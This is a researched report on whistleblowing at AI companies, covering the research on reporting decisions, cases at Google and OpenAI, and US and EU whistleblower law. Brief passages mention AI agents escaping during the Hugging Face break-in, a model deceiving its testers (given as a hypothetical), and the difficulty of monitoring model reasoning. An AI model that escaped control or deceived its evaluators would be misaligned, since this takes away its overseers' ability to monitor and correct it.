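Employees report problems more often than this experiment suggests, though usually only to someone inside the organisation. In 2010, the US Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that oversees the fair treatment of federal employees, surveyed 42,020 of them. Dungan, Young and Waytz analysed the answers in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (2019). In the previous year, 3,770 employees had seen illegal or wasteful activity or obtained direct evidence of it. Of these, 1,764 (47%) said they had reported it to someone who could act, and 1,312 (35%) had told nobody. Most of the others had told only friends,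 family or co-workers.

Only 359 of the 3,770, just under 10%, had gone to someone outside their agency, such as the police, Congress or the press, and 272 of those had also reported the problem internally. Employees are therefore much more willing to tell a manager than an outsider. The manager may fix the problem or bury it, and the public usually won't find out in either case.

### Loyalty and fairness

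Reporting a colleague can feel both fair and disloyal. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) reports five studies of this conflict. In one, 83 people rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report each of seven offences, ranging from stealing a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. The average rating fell from 5.3 when the offender was a stranger to 4.5 for a close friend and 4.3 for a close relative.

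In another study, 142 people wrote short essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. Those who argued for fairness were then more willing to report offences (5.0 compared with 4.5). The essays made the most difference when the offender was a friend or relative and hardly any when the offender was a stranger. An engineer may therefore find it harder to report close colleagues than an auditor who barely knows them would.

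These were mostly imagined situations, and none of the participants risked their career. But Dungan and colleagues found a similar pattern among the federal employees. Employees who cared more about people outside their organisation were more likely to have reported misconduct, while those who worried more about harming their colleagues or their agency's reputation were less likely to have done so. The second link weakened once the researchers controlled for how frequent and costly the misconduct was. The survey took place after the events, so reporting misconduct may also have led people to see themselves as more caring.

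Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) describe whistleblowing as partly a choice between loyalties, for instance to a small team or to society. An AI researcher may feel loyal to her colleagues, to her company's stated mission and to the people its products will affect. If she believes her employer is more careful than its rivals, she may also worry that a scandal would help those rivals.

Colleagues may turn against someone who speaks out, especially if they took part in the misconduct themselves. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) review several studies in which people who had behaved badly denigrated those who objected.

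### When several people know

Employees are less likely to report a problem if they think everyone knows about it. Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019) describes three studies by Insiya Hussain, Subra Tangirala and colleagues: a survey of 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, and experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults. In all three, people were less willing to speak up when more of their colleagues knew about a problem, because each felt someone else could do it. This held after the researchers accounted for whether people felt safe speaking up and thought it would help.

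*Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) measured how the presence of a second insider affects whistleblowing in a game played for money. One player divides a sum among several others, and only some of them know how large the sum is. When it is large, an insider who reveals its size helps the others recognise an unfair offer but gains nothing. About 60% of insiders revealed it when nobody else could, but only 20% did when a second insider could too.

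If two insiders each have an independent 20% chance of speaking up, there is a 36% chance that at least one does. The others were more likely than that to learn the truth when only one person knew it. When insiders stood to gain by revealing the size, adding a second insider did not have this effect.

Large companies have many more witnesses, which makes up for some of this. In the earlier calculation, ten developers who each had a 26% chance of objecting gave a 95% chance of at least one objection. If each became only a third as likely to object because the others knew too, as in the game, the chance would fall to about 60%. Many employees at the frontier companies reportedly share the same doubts about unreleased models, and each may be waiting for someone else to speak. But people who know their colleagues agree with them can also act together, as Google's employees did over Project Maven.

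### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Experiments can't show what happens to people who do speak out, so the 30 cases that Beri and Baker collected are more useful here. They picked the cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group, and spent 90 to 180 minutes on a typical case, reading interviews and news reports. They often give a range instead of one number because some facts remained unclear. For example, they found retaliation in 17 of the 30 cases and could not rule it out in three more, so they put the rate at 57–67%.

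Retaliation includes dismissing, demoting, suing or excluding someone because they raised a concern. In this sample, 27–37% of the whistleblowers were harassed and 20–30% were unfairly dismissed. At least four people received death threats. Speaking out harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, and at least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering it. But at least 83% made their last report to an outsider, which means many of those who first reported internally later went outside. Most had moral motives, but at least a third also seemed to hold a grudge and 27% had a financial motive.

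The sample's bias towards famous, successful cases affects each figure differently.

| Finding | Probable effect of studying famous, successful cases |
|---|---|
| At least 87% had a moral motive | May be too high, because admired whistleblowers attract sympathetic coverage. |
| 57–67% suffered retaliation | Probably too high for reports in general, because retaliation attracts journalists and can drive people to go public. |
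| 43–57% suffered career harm | Could be too high or too low. A quiet report may do less harm, but fame helps some people find new work. |
| 50% first reported inside | Probably too low, because a problem that a manager quietly fixes rarely becomes famous. |
| 13% sought anonymity | Probably too low, because a story with a named hero is more likely to become famous. |

Broader surveys support some of these corrections. Among federal employees who had reported misconduct to someone able to act, 95% had at some point told someone inside their agency. According to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Special Counsel Commends MSPB Study on Whistleblowing* (2011), about a third of those who believed they had been identified as the source perceived threats or reprisals. That is roughly half the rate among the famous cases. But government employees are often harder to fire than engineers at a private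 company, so the rate at AI companies could be higher than a third.

The figure for anonymity may be less distorted than it looks, since ACFE found that 14% of tips about fraud were anonymous.

### Is a report worth the risk?

An insider who wants a problem fixed has to weigh what she may lose against the chance that her report will help. In a simple version of this choice, she reports the problem if

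**r × V > q × K**

Here r is the chance that her report leads to a repair, and V is the value she places on that repair in money. The chance that her employer retaliates is q, and K is what she would lose if it did.

Suppose an employee who reports a problem has a 50% chance of losing $3 million in pay and shares, and a 20% chance of getting the problem fixed. Her expected loss is $1.5 million, so reporting is worthwhile only if she values the fix at more than $7.5 million ($1.5 million divided by 20%). That is more than most people own, so even someone who cares a great deal may stay silent.

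| Invented case | Chance of losing $3 million | Chance of a repair | Value she must place on the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 20% | $7.5 million |
| Retaliation half as likely | 25% | 20% | $3.75 million |
| Repair twice as likely | 50% | 40% | $3.75 million |
| Retaliation certain | 100% | 20% | $15 million |
| Repair half as likely | 50% | 10% | $15 million |

Doubt that anyone will act on a report deters insiders as much as fear of retaliation does. Doubling the chance that the problem gets fixed encourages reporting exactly as much as halving the chance of retaliation. If nobody will act on a report, even a small risk of retaliation is enough to deter an insider from making it.

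By the same reasoning, an insider has less reason to report a problem when her colleagues might report it too. Suppose the chance of a repair is already 15% because of them, and her own report would raise it to 20%. She would take the full risk for an extra five percentage points, so reporting would make sense only if she valued the repair at $30 million or more.

Research on real whistleblowers also suggests that doubt that anyone will act matters about as much as fear of retaliation. In Beri and Baker's sample, 40–83% of the whistleblowers had to overcome a lack of trust that anyone would act, and 43–83% a fear of retaliation. MSPB's *Blowing the Whistle* compared surveys from 1992 and 2010 and found that federal employees were more likely to tell management about a problem if they believed managers wanted to know and would deal with it. According to FEDweek, the Government Accountability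 Project told a Senate hearing that the hope of making a difference matters most, followed by fear of retaliation.

Dungan and colleagues found that fear of reprisal predicted whether employees said they would report misconduct in future, but not whether they had reported it. Employees who doubted that the misconduct was serious enough, or that they had enough proof, were more likely to have stayed silent. Fear still seems to have played some part, because employees who cared most about anonymity and protection were less likely to have reported anything.

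Whistleblowers may have good reason to doubt that anyone will act. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year, and Beri and Baker cite criticism that only 30 to 50 employees sort them. Each employee would then have to sort roughly 500 to 800 tips a year, or two or three every working day.

Few people make this choice by formal calculation. Some feel a duty to speak whatever the odds, and others can't live with having kept quiet. The formula leaves out how hard it is for these people to stay silent. But organisations that want to hear about problems can't rely on having such people in every team.

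### Why AI problems are harder to report than fraud

An accountant who finds a forged invoice knows that someone has broken the law, and she can show the invoice to the police. An AI researcher who thinks her company cut its safety tests short to beat a rival may have no comparable proof, and the law may not require those tests. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that whistleblower protection often covers only reports of illegal conduct, so she may be unprotected if she reports her concern. The authorities may also have no power to act on it.

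The harm may also lie in the future or never happen. If a model deceives its testers in a few artificial situations, that may be an early sign of disaster or a quirk that the next version won't have. This uncertainty makes it much harder for an insider to justify speaking out. If the researcher in the first row of the table thinks there is only a 10% chance that the danger is real, preventing a real danger would have to be worth $75 million to her. She may also expect her colleagues to call her an alarmist, and she can't prove them wrong until the harm occurs.

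An insider's evidence may consist of test results that only a few hundred specialists can interpret. Ganz and Koch want the agencies that receive such reports to have their own technical experts, because agencies without them may not be able to respond. The evidence is often confidential too. An employee who copies internal documents may break a contract or reveal a trade secret, even if the problem they describe is real. Katyal described Christopher Wylie, who exposed Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, as one of the first and few technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking a nondisclosure agreement.

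Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so a researcher who loses her job at one has far fewer places to do the same work than a nurse who loses her job at a hospital. People at these companies also tend to know one another. Beri and Baker expect the social consequences of speaking out to be serious in such a tight-knit industry, and social pressure was already an obstacle for 47–77% of the whistleblowers they studied.

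Employees who leave can forfeit valuable shares. According to self-reported figures cited by Ganz and Koch, the median pay of engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in shares or similar rights, which are worth more if the company's value rises. An employee who loses her job may lose several years of such payments at once.

AI companies may not need to dismiss anyone to discourage reports. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former employees of frontier companies. Many did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. One expected that using it would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". An employee who gets duller projects or stops hearing about important meetings after making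 a report will find it hard to prove that the report was the reason.

Some features of the industry make it easier to speak up. Skilled engineers can find well-paid work outside the frontier companies, and journalists are eager for their stories. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that Koch runs to support insiders, counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists, which it says is more than in earlier years. Most of these people would probably not appear on lists of famous whistleblowers.

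### Mistaken reports and legitimate secrets

More reports are not always better, because some will be wrong. An engineer may see an alarming test result without knowing that another team has already fixed the fault. Even careful people will raise many false alarms if real dangers are rare. Suppose employees see 100 worrying test results, of which ten point to a real danger, and they report eight of those ten and 18 of the 90 harmless ones. They are four times as likely to report a real danger as a harmless result, but 18 of their 26 reports are still mistaken.

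Checking 26 reports to find eight real dangers may be well worth the effort for a company. But a false public accusation can ruin a careful team's reputation before anyone checks the claim, and it may also lead managers to ignore the next warning.

Companies also have good reasons to keep some things secret. A document that proves a model's safeguards are weak may also explain how to get past them. Details of how a company stores its model weights could help a thief steal them, and the thief may not keep the company's safety promises. Colleagues need to discuss half-formed worries without having them reported in the press. If managers fear leaks, they may show test results to fewer people, which leaves fewer witnesses the next time something goes wrong.

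These are arguments for telling someone who can check the evidence and keep it confidential, such as a board member or a regulator. They are weaker arguments for silence, and a company that wants to hide a problem can use them too. A warning can also leave out the dangerous details, since an attacker would learn very little from hearing that a company skipped the tests it promised.

Internal reporting channels let companies catch mistakes before they do much damage. ACFE found that frauds lasted a median of 11 months and caused a median loss of $100,000 at organisations with formal reporting channels, compared with 17 months and $150,000 at those without. Well-run organisations may be more likely to have such channels, so the channels may not explain the whole difference. The channels also work only if employees trust them, and those who don't may go straight to a journalist or say nothing.

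## What has happened to people who raised concerns at AI companies?

Most of the people known for raising concerns at AI companies have since left or lost their jobs. Their employers usually changed something afterwards, but often denied that the concern had anything to do with the departure. People raised their concerns through different routes, which carry different risks and give outsiders different kinds of evidence.

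### Ways to take a concern outside

Leaking means passing on confidential information without permission, usually to a journalist and often anonymously. In August 2025, journalists obtained a 200-page internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors. After they published it, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, according to AIWI. A leak can give the public evidence, but the leaker usually breaks a contract, and the company may try to identify them. AIWI also reports that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories with staff messages and documents to work out which employees could have known the leaked information.

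A public warning, such as Jacob Coxon's, need not reveal anything confidential, so readers have to decide how far to trust the person who gives it. Coxon also resigned, but many people resign without saying why. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling AI more capable than people, said when he left in May 2024 that safety at the company had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He then joined Anthropic. By August 2024, around half of OpenAI's safety staff had left within a few months.

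People can report concerns confidentially to a regulator, prosecutor or legislator, who may have the power to investigate. Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate because the company's image generator produced violent and sexualised pictures. He chose to make his report public.

### Timnit Gebru at Google

In late 2020, Timnit Gebru, who had co-written the Gender Shades audit, co-led Google's AI ethics research team. She and several colleagues wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including the energy they use and the prejudices they absorb from their training text. Her manager approved the paper, according to AIWI, but executives blocked it. Google told her to withdraw it or remove its employees' names. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google didn't tell her, she would arrange a date to leave. She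 also criticised Google's treatment of women and minorities in an email to an internal group.

Google ended Gebru's employment at once and said it was accepting her resignation. She said Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said that she and her co-authors had submitted the paper for review a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at short notice.

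About 7,000 people signed a letter protesting Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, and members of Congress questioned the company. Google's chief executive apologised for the doubts her departure had caused among staff. In February 2021, Google put its work on responsible AI under a new leader and changed its procedures for reviewing research and handling departures. It also dismissed the ethics team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

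AIWI says the case contributed to Google's responsible AI unit. But the ethics team lost both its leaders within three months, so the next researcher with an unwelcome paper was probably no better off. Gebru's paper came out in March 2021 and became one of the best-known critiques of language models. She later founded an independent research institute.

### OpenAI's exit contracts

A non-disparagement clause bars current or former employees from criticising the company. Companies often pay departing staff extra to accept one. OpenAI instead threatened to take away something its employees had already earned.

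OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its profits. The units vested over time, and employees would normally keep vested units after leaving. But OpenAI's documents allowed it to cancel them if a departing employee didn't sign a release, typically within 60 days. The release contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause and forbade the employee to mention that the clause existed. Former employees had another reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The units didn't trade on a stock exchange, so former employees could usually sell them only in sales that the company arranged.

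Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and safety at OpenAI, refused to sign away his right to criticise the company when he left in 2024. According to AIWI, he risked about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. An employee who reports a problem may or may not suffer retaliation, but under this contract Kokotajlo stood to lose his units in the company merely for keeping the right to criticise it later. If he had thought his criticism had a 20% chance of getting a problem fixed, he would have had to value that fix at at least $10 million for the refusal to be worthwhile ($2 million divided by 20%).

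The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the contracts in Vox on 17 May 2024. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested units and never would. He said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained the provision. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI said it would remove the clause from its exit papers, not take back vested units, and release former employees from their promises, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

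The number of people the reversal freed is uncertain. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, cited by AIWI, more than 500 former employees had been under the clause and only five had publicly confirmed their release. Others may have received OpenAI's notice and seen no reason to announce it.

OpenAI retreated quickly and fairly completely. Piper had the documents, so OpenAI couldn't deny what they contained, and it lost little by dropping a threat it said it had never carried out. The contracts also harmed the skilled people OpenAI needed to recruit. In July, insiders complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before speaking to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such reports.

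OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy that October. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticises the policy for giving few details about how OpenAI would protect employees. Reports also go through the legal team, which would have to defend the company in a dispute. Anthropic later prepared to publish a policy too, and Karl Koch of AIWI was pleased that no scandal had forced it to.

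### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the "Right to Warn"

In April 2024, a month before the exit contracts became public, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company's reason was leaking, but they could not establish what the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had joined the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023.

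Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June that he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI was badly protected against foreign spies. He said he sent it to members of the board after a serious security incident and received a formal warning for doing so. According to him, OpenAI later told him the memo was a major reason it was dismissing him rather than warning him again. He said the alleged leak was a document about preparing for more powerful AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He said OpenAI objected to a line in it about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

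OpenAI said that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised internally and with the board did not lead to his dismissal, and that it disagreed with many of his claims. Both accounts could be partly true. He may have broken a rule by sharing the document, and OpenAI may have enforced the rule more strictly because he had annoyed people. He later founded an investment fund, so losing the job did not ruin him.

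On 4 June 2024, the same day that interview appeared, 13 people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two had links to Google DeepMind, and some signed anonymously. They argued that confidentiality agreements kept the people who best understood the risks from speaking about them. They asked AI companies to make four promises:

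1. Not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that people have already earned.
2. To set up an anonymous way for current and former employees to take such concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. To support open criticism, and let staff voice concerns about risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

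Companies had the most reason to resist the fourth request, because it would let an employee decide when the other channels had failed and what the public needed to know. The signatories wrote in the letter that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that this last resort should exist only until a company had a working anonymous channel.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the letter accused OpenAI of recklessness but gave few details. That made it less persuasive, since readers couldn't tell which danger the signatories had seen. But the agreements the letter criticized may have stopped them from giving examples. OpenAI said rigorous debate was crucial and its staff already had an anonymous hotline. California's SB 53 and a proposed federal law on AI whistleblowers later took up some of the signatories' concerns,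 though AIWI says nobody knows how directly Kokotajlo's case influenced them.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

The most disputed recent case began with the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI asked the evaluation group METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Korbak and Balesni also studied whether people can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. Korbak had been trying to find out why this had become harder with OpenAI's Astra models.

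| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI reveals the break-in. |
| Late August | METR publishes a detailed report on it. |
| 1 September | The Information reports security concerns about a technique used in Astra. |
| 10–11 September | Balesni posts that he sees a more than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone. Korbak posts that he is unhappy with much of what OpenAI does, and glad he is allowed to say so. |
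| 1 October | The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI has dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang. |
| 8 October | The three publish a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. |
| 9 October | OpenAI defends the dismissals. |
| 29 October | Twenty House Democrats write to Altman about them. |

OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI did not say what information was involved.

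The researchers gave separate accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Forlini (2026) compared these with the company's account in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | It found a pattern of misconduct that broke its rules on information. | Balesni believes it was for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. |
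| Did contact with METR play a part? | OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR. | Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. |
| What did Wang do? | OpenAI gave no public details. | She says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. |

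In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of The Information's story about Astra. They wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time, and that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also worried that OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside evaluators less access.

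More details emerged later in October. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI reportedly dismissed the researchers after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing-message Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research. The three say they never shared confidential OpenAI information outside the company.

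Disappearing messages make both accounts harder to check. OpenAI can reasonably object that it can't tell what left the company, but many people use the setting for ordinary privacy, and once the messages are gone, the researchers can't use them to prove their innocence. Redwood was also not simply an outsider, since OpenAI said it had worked with both METR and Redwood to assess the Hugging Face incident, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). Outside evaluators can't do such work unless someone at the company gives them nonpublic information, so the dispute may be about which details the researchers could share and how.

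No one disputes the three researchers' roles, their dismissals or OpenAI's decision to bring in METR. No public evidence shows what the researchers shared, or that OpenAI dismissed them for their views. Tech Times UK found no reporting that linked the dismissals to their September posts. By the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the petition calling for preparations to slow AI development, so if the company was punishing criticism alone, it could have dismissed hundreds of others. But an employee who helps outsiders investigate a company is more awkward for it than a petition.

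The timing doesn't settle the question either. Safety researchers who work with outside groups are the people most likely to criticise the company and also the most likely to break its rules on information, even by accident, so one would expect dismissals among them under either explanation. It would be more useful to know whether OpenAI treated other employees the same way when they broke the same rules but had not criticised it.

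OpenAI may have good reasons for saying so little. A fuller explanation could reveal the information it wants to protect, damage the researchers' reputations or lead to a lawsuit. A company whose models are valuable to spies also has to enforce its rules even when the people who break them mean well. OpenAI could still show its evidence in confidence to someone independent, who could then tell staff whether the dismissals were justified.

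Even if OpenAI's account is true, the dismissals may discourage other employees if they don't know which rule was broken. Korbak and colleagues wrote that staff were "left guessing where the line is". An engineer in that position may decide that any contact with an outside evaluator risks retaliation. Kokotajlo had already described a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of advanced AI to Fortune (2024). OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment.

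In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. They set a deadline of 13 November, but no reply appears to have been made public by early December. The letter also asked OpenAI to maintain a pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until there was independent oversight. OpenAI said on the same day that its new monitoring system, when run on records of the Hugging Face break-in, raised the alarm more than 30 hours in advance. That is a useful response to the break-in, but it doesn't address whether employees can safely talk to METR.

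Another dismissal at OpenAI had led to a similar dispute eight months earlier. Tech Brew (2026) reported in February that the company had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive. She had opposed the planned release of erotica on ChatGPT, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

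### What the famous cases leave out

AIWI compared six people who had put their names to concerns about AI or large technology companies.

| Person and company | Concern | What happened to the person | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson, Google | A censored search engine for China | Resigned after about a month of seeking answers internally | Google ended the project. |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | The blocked paper on language models | Lost her job | Google reorganised its work on responsible AI. |
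| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Harm that the company knew about and concealed | Disclosed internal documents and testified | Her testimony influenced British and EU online safety laws. |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Safety, after an incident he helped to prevent | Won two legal cases and about £10,000, but remains unemployed | His reports contributed to a recall of 2 million vehicles. |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Safety and the exit contracts | Left and risked about $2 million | OpenAI withdrew the clause. |
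| Shane Jones, Microsoft | Violent and sexualised images | Kept his job | Microsoft updated some safety features but kept the product on the market. |

AIWI found that all six had tried internal channels before going outside, and that each company made some kind of change. The order of these steps is evidence that whistleblowers don't usually go to the press at the first disagreement. Transformer's article, by a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, describes a similar pattern, in which people usually raise a concern informally more than once, then try the official channel, and approach the media last.

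The finding that change always followed is much weaker evidence. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases before choosing these six and the 16 anonymous ones, and a case is more likely to become well known if something came of it. "Some change" also covers anything from cancelling a project to updating a filter. AIWI relied on public information and did not ask the companies for their side. It also can't establish how much each person contributed to the result.

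Famous cases also can't show how often companies resolve concerns privately. Suppose employees at each of two companies raise 200 serious concerns. The first company fixes 190, its employees drop four, and six become public. The second fixes only 20, its employees drop 174, and six become public. Outsiders see six cases at each company, so they can't tell which one fixes most of the problems its employees raise.

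According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The public probably heard about this exchange only because the agents escaped. The warning would probably have stayed private if the executives had acted on it and prevented the break-in.

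A company could make up for some of this by publishing how many concerns its staff raise and how it resolves them. Koch has asked for such figures, but OpenAI had not agreed to provide them when Transformer published its article. The numbers would need some interpretation, since few reports could mean either that a company has few problems or that its employees are afraid to raise them.

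## How much do legal protection and rewards change an insider's choice?

American law protects and pays people who report securities fraud, but it offers much less to those who warn about dangerous AI. No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers from retaliation, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains. Congress has instead protected workers in particular industries, such as railways and food processing. Everyone else depends on state law and judges' decisions, which are hard to predict.

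Most frontier companies have their headquarters in California, whose general whistleblower law protects employees who report a breach of any law to the government or to a superior. It doesn't protect employees who report a danger that breaks no law, and many AI insiders worry about such dangers. Since January 2026, a second Californian law, SB 53, has protected some reports of this kind.

### What a whistleblower law has to settle

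A protected disclosure is a report for which the law shields an insider from retaliation. Whether a report qualifies depends on what it contains, who receives it and who makes it, and an insider who misjudges any of these may have no protection. For example, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the Enron accounting scandal to protect employees who report fraud at listed companies. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) recount in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases failed because the Labor Department read the law narrowly. Many of those whistleblowers worked for a listed company's private subsidiary.

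A whistleblower law also has to specify whether a contract can forbid reporting and what happens if the employer retaliates. The table compares SB 53 with the EU's rules and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress.

| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Cover breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Introduced in May 2025 |
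| Whom does it protect? | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, volunteers, applicants and former staff, plus their helpers and relatives | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What may they report? | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act and of EU law in certain other fields | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, and failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" |
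| To whom? | The state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power over the matter | The employer or a public authority, and in some cases the public | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress, or someone in the company with power over the matter |
| Can a contract forbid it? | No | No | No |
| What follows retaliation? | Damages, legal fees and court orders to stop it | Compensation, temporary court orders and national penalties | The job back, double back pay and damages |
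| Is there a reward? | No | No | No |

Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the act. Before August 2026, someone who reported such a breach could rely on the directive only if the conduct also broke EU law in another field it covers, such as product safety or data protection.

The federal bill has sponsors from both parties, but as of June 2026 it had not moved since its referral to a committee (Legisletter, *S. 1792*). That month, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress has to pass a defence bill.

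A federal law could also leave some insiders worse off. The U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, includes a section against retaliation. It would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Californian employees would be worse off if a weaker federal protection replaced the state one.

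### A safety researcher who fears a catastrophe

Suppose a safety researcher in California finds that her company's new model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Her managers plan to release it anyway, and she wants to tell the state's Attorney General.

SB 53 would probably protect her. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must cause the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, which fits her case; by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

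She could lose that protection if the story changed slightly. If the model helped people make ordinary explosives, or helped a human hacker attack a power grid, the risk would fall outside the definition however many people it threatened. It could also fall outside if hundreds of people might die, but in separate incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that the high threshold may deter people from reporting, since nobody can precisely calculate the harm from a new kind of AI system. New York's law, by contrast, covers significant danger to even one person.

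Her legal protection also depends on her job. An engineer who worked on advertising and came across the same test results might not count as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to safety probably qualify, but courts may have to decide which ones do.

The advertising engineer could also have reported the company with legal protection if it had broken SB 53 itself, because California's general law lets any employee report a breach. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. It also forbids materially false statements about those risks. If the company had promised in its framework to have outside tests done before every launch and then skipped them, the engineer could have reported that to the government with legal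 protection. He would not have had that right if the company had made the same promise only as a voluntary commitment.

This makes the wording of the frameworks more important, because an engineer can hardly report a breach of a framework that commits the company to nothing definite. A company can promise little, or change a promise and publish its reasons within 30 days.

The law also covers only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI knew of two companies that publicly met the computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI also met the revenue threshold. The law would not cover a company that built an equally dangerous model with computing below the threshold.

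Under the EU's rules, the researcher would need to report a breach. She might well have one, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the severe risks they pose. She could go to the European Commission's AI Office, which has a reporting channel specifically for AI. But if she works in San Francisco under a Californian contract, she would probably struggle to enforce European protection against her employer.

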